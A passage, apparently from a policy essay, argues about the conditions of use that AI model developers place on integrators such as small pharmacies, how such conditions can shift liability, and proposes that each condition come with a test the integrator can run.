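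The developer could begin with a few common uses, such as answering questions from approved documents, and make no claims about others. An integrator with an unusual product would be no worse off than it is now, and would at least know that nobody had tested the model for its purpose. The developer can also describe some failures without knowing the use. For example, it can report that the model sometimes drops the last item of a long list. Only the integrator can judge how serious that is, because the same omission is a nuisance in a recipe but dangerous in a list of drug interactions.

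More worryingly, developers could use the conditions to protect themselves. A condition such as "the integrator shall ensure that all outputs are safe for their intended use" would make the integrator responsible for the whole problem. After an accident, the developer could cite this condition, even though an integrator such as a pharmacy with three branches could never have tested the model as thoroughly as the developer. Even the well-qualified team in the RobotCorp trial did not finish an argument about one risk in 12 weeks.

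Distributors make this harder. NVIDIA offers an older version of IBM's guardrail on its website, with a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed the model and that it was built to a third party's requirements. The notice describes each party's role fairly, but a pharmacy that got the guardrail there would have to work out which company, if either, would stand behind a condition of use.

The small pharmacy's safety depends on the conditions even if nobody writes them down, so leaving them out would not protect it. EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to give integrators some documentation, but this does not ensure that integrators can meet the conditions. A better safeguard would be to require that each condition come with a test the integrator can run and an estimate of its cost. If the developer could not supply such a test, it would have to make its claim without the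 condition. This rule would exclude a condition such as "Ensure that all outputs are safe", but it would allow the 500 questions for the system prompt, because the developer writes them once and a pharmacy of any size can run them after each edit.
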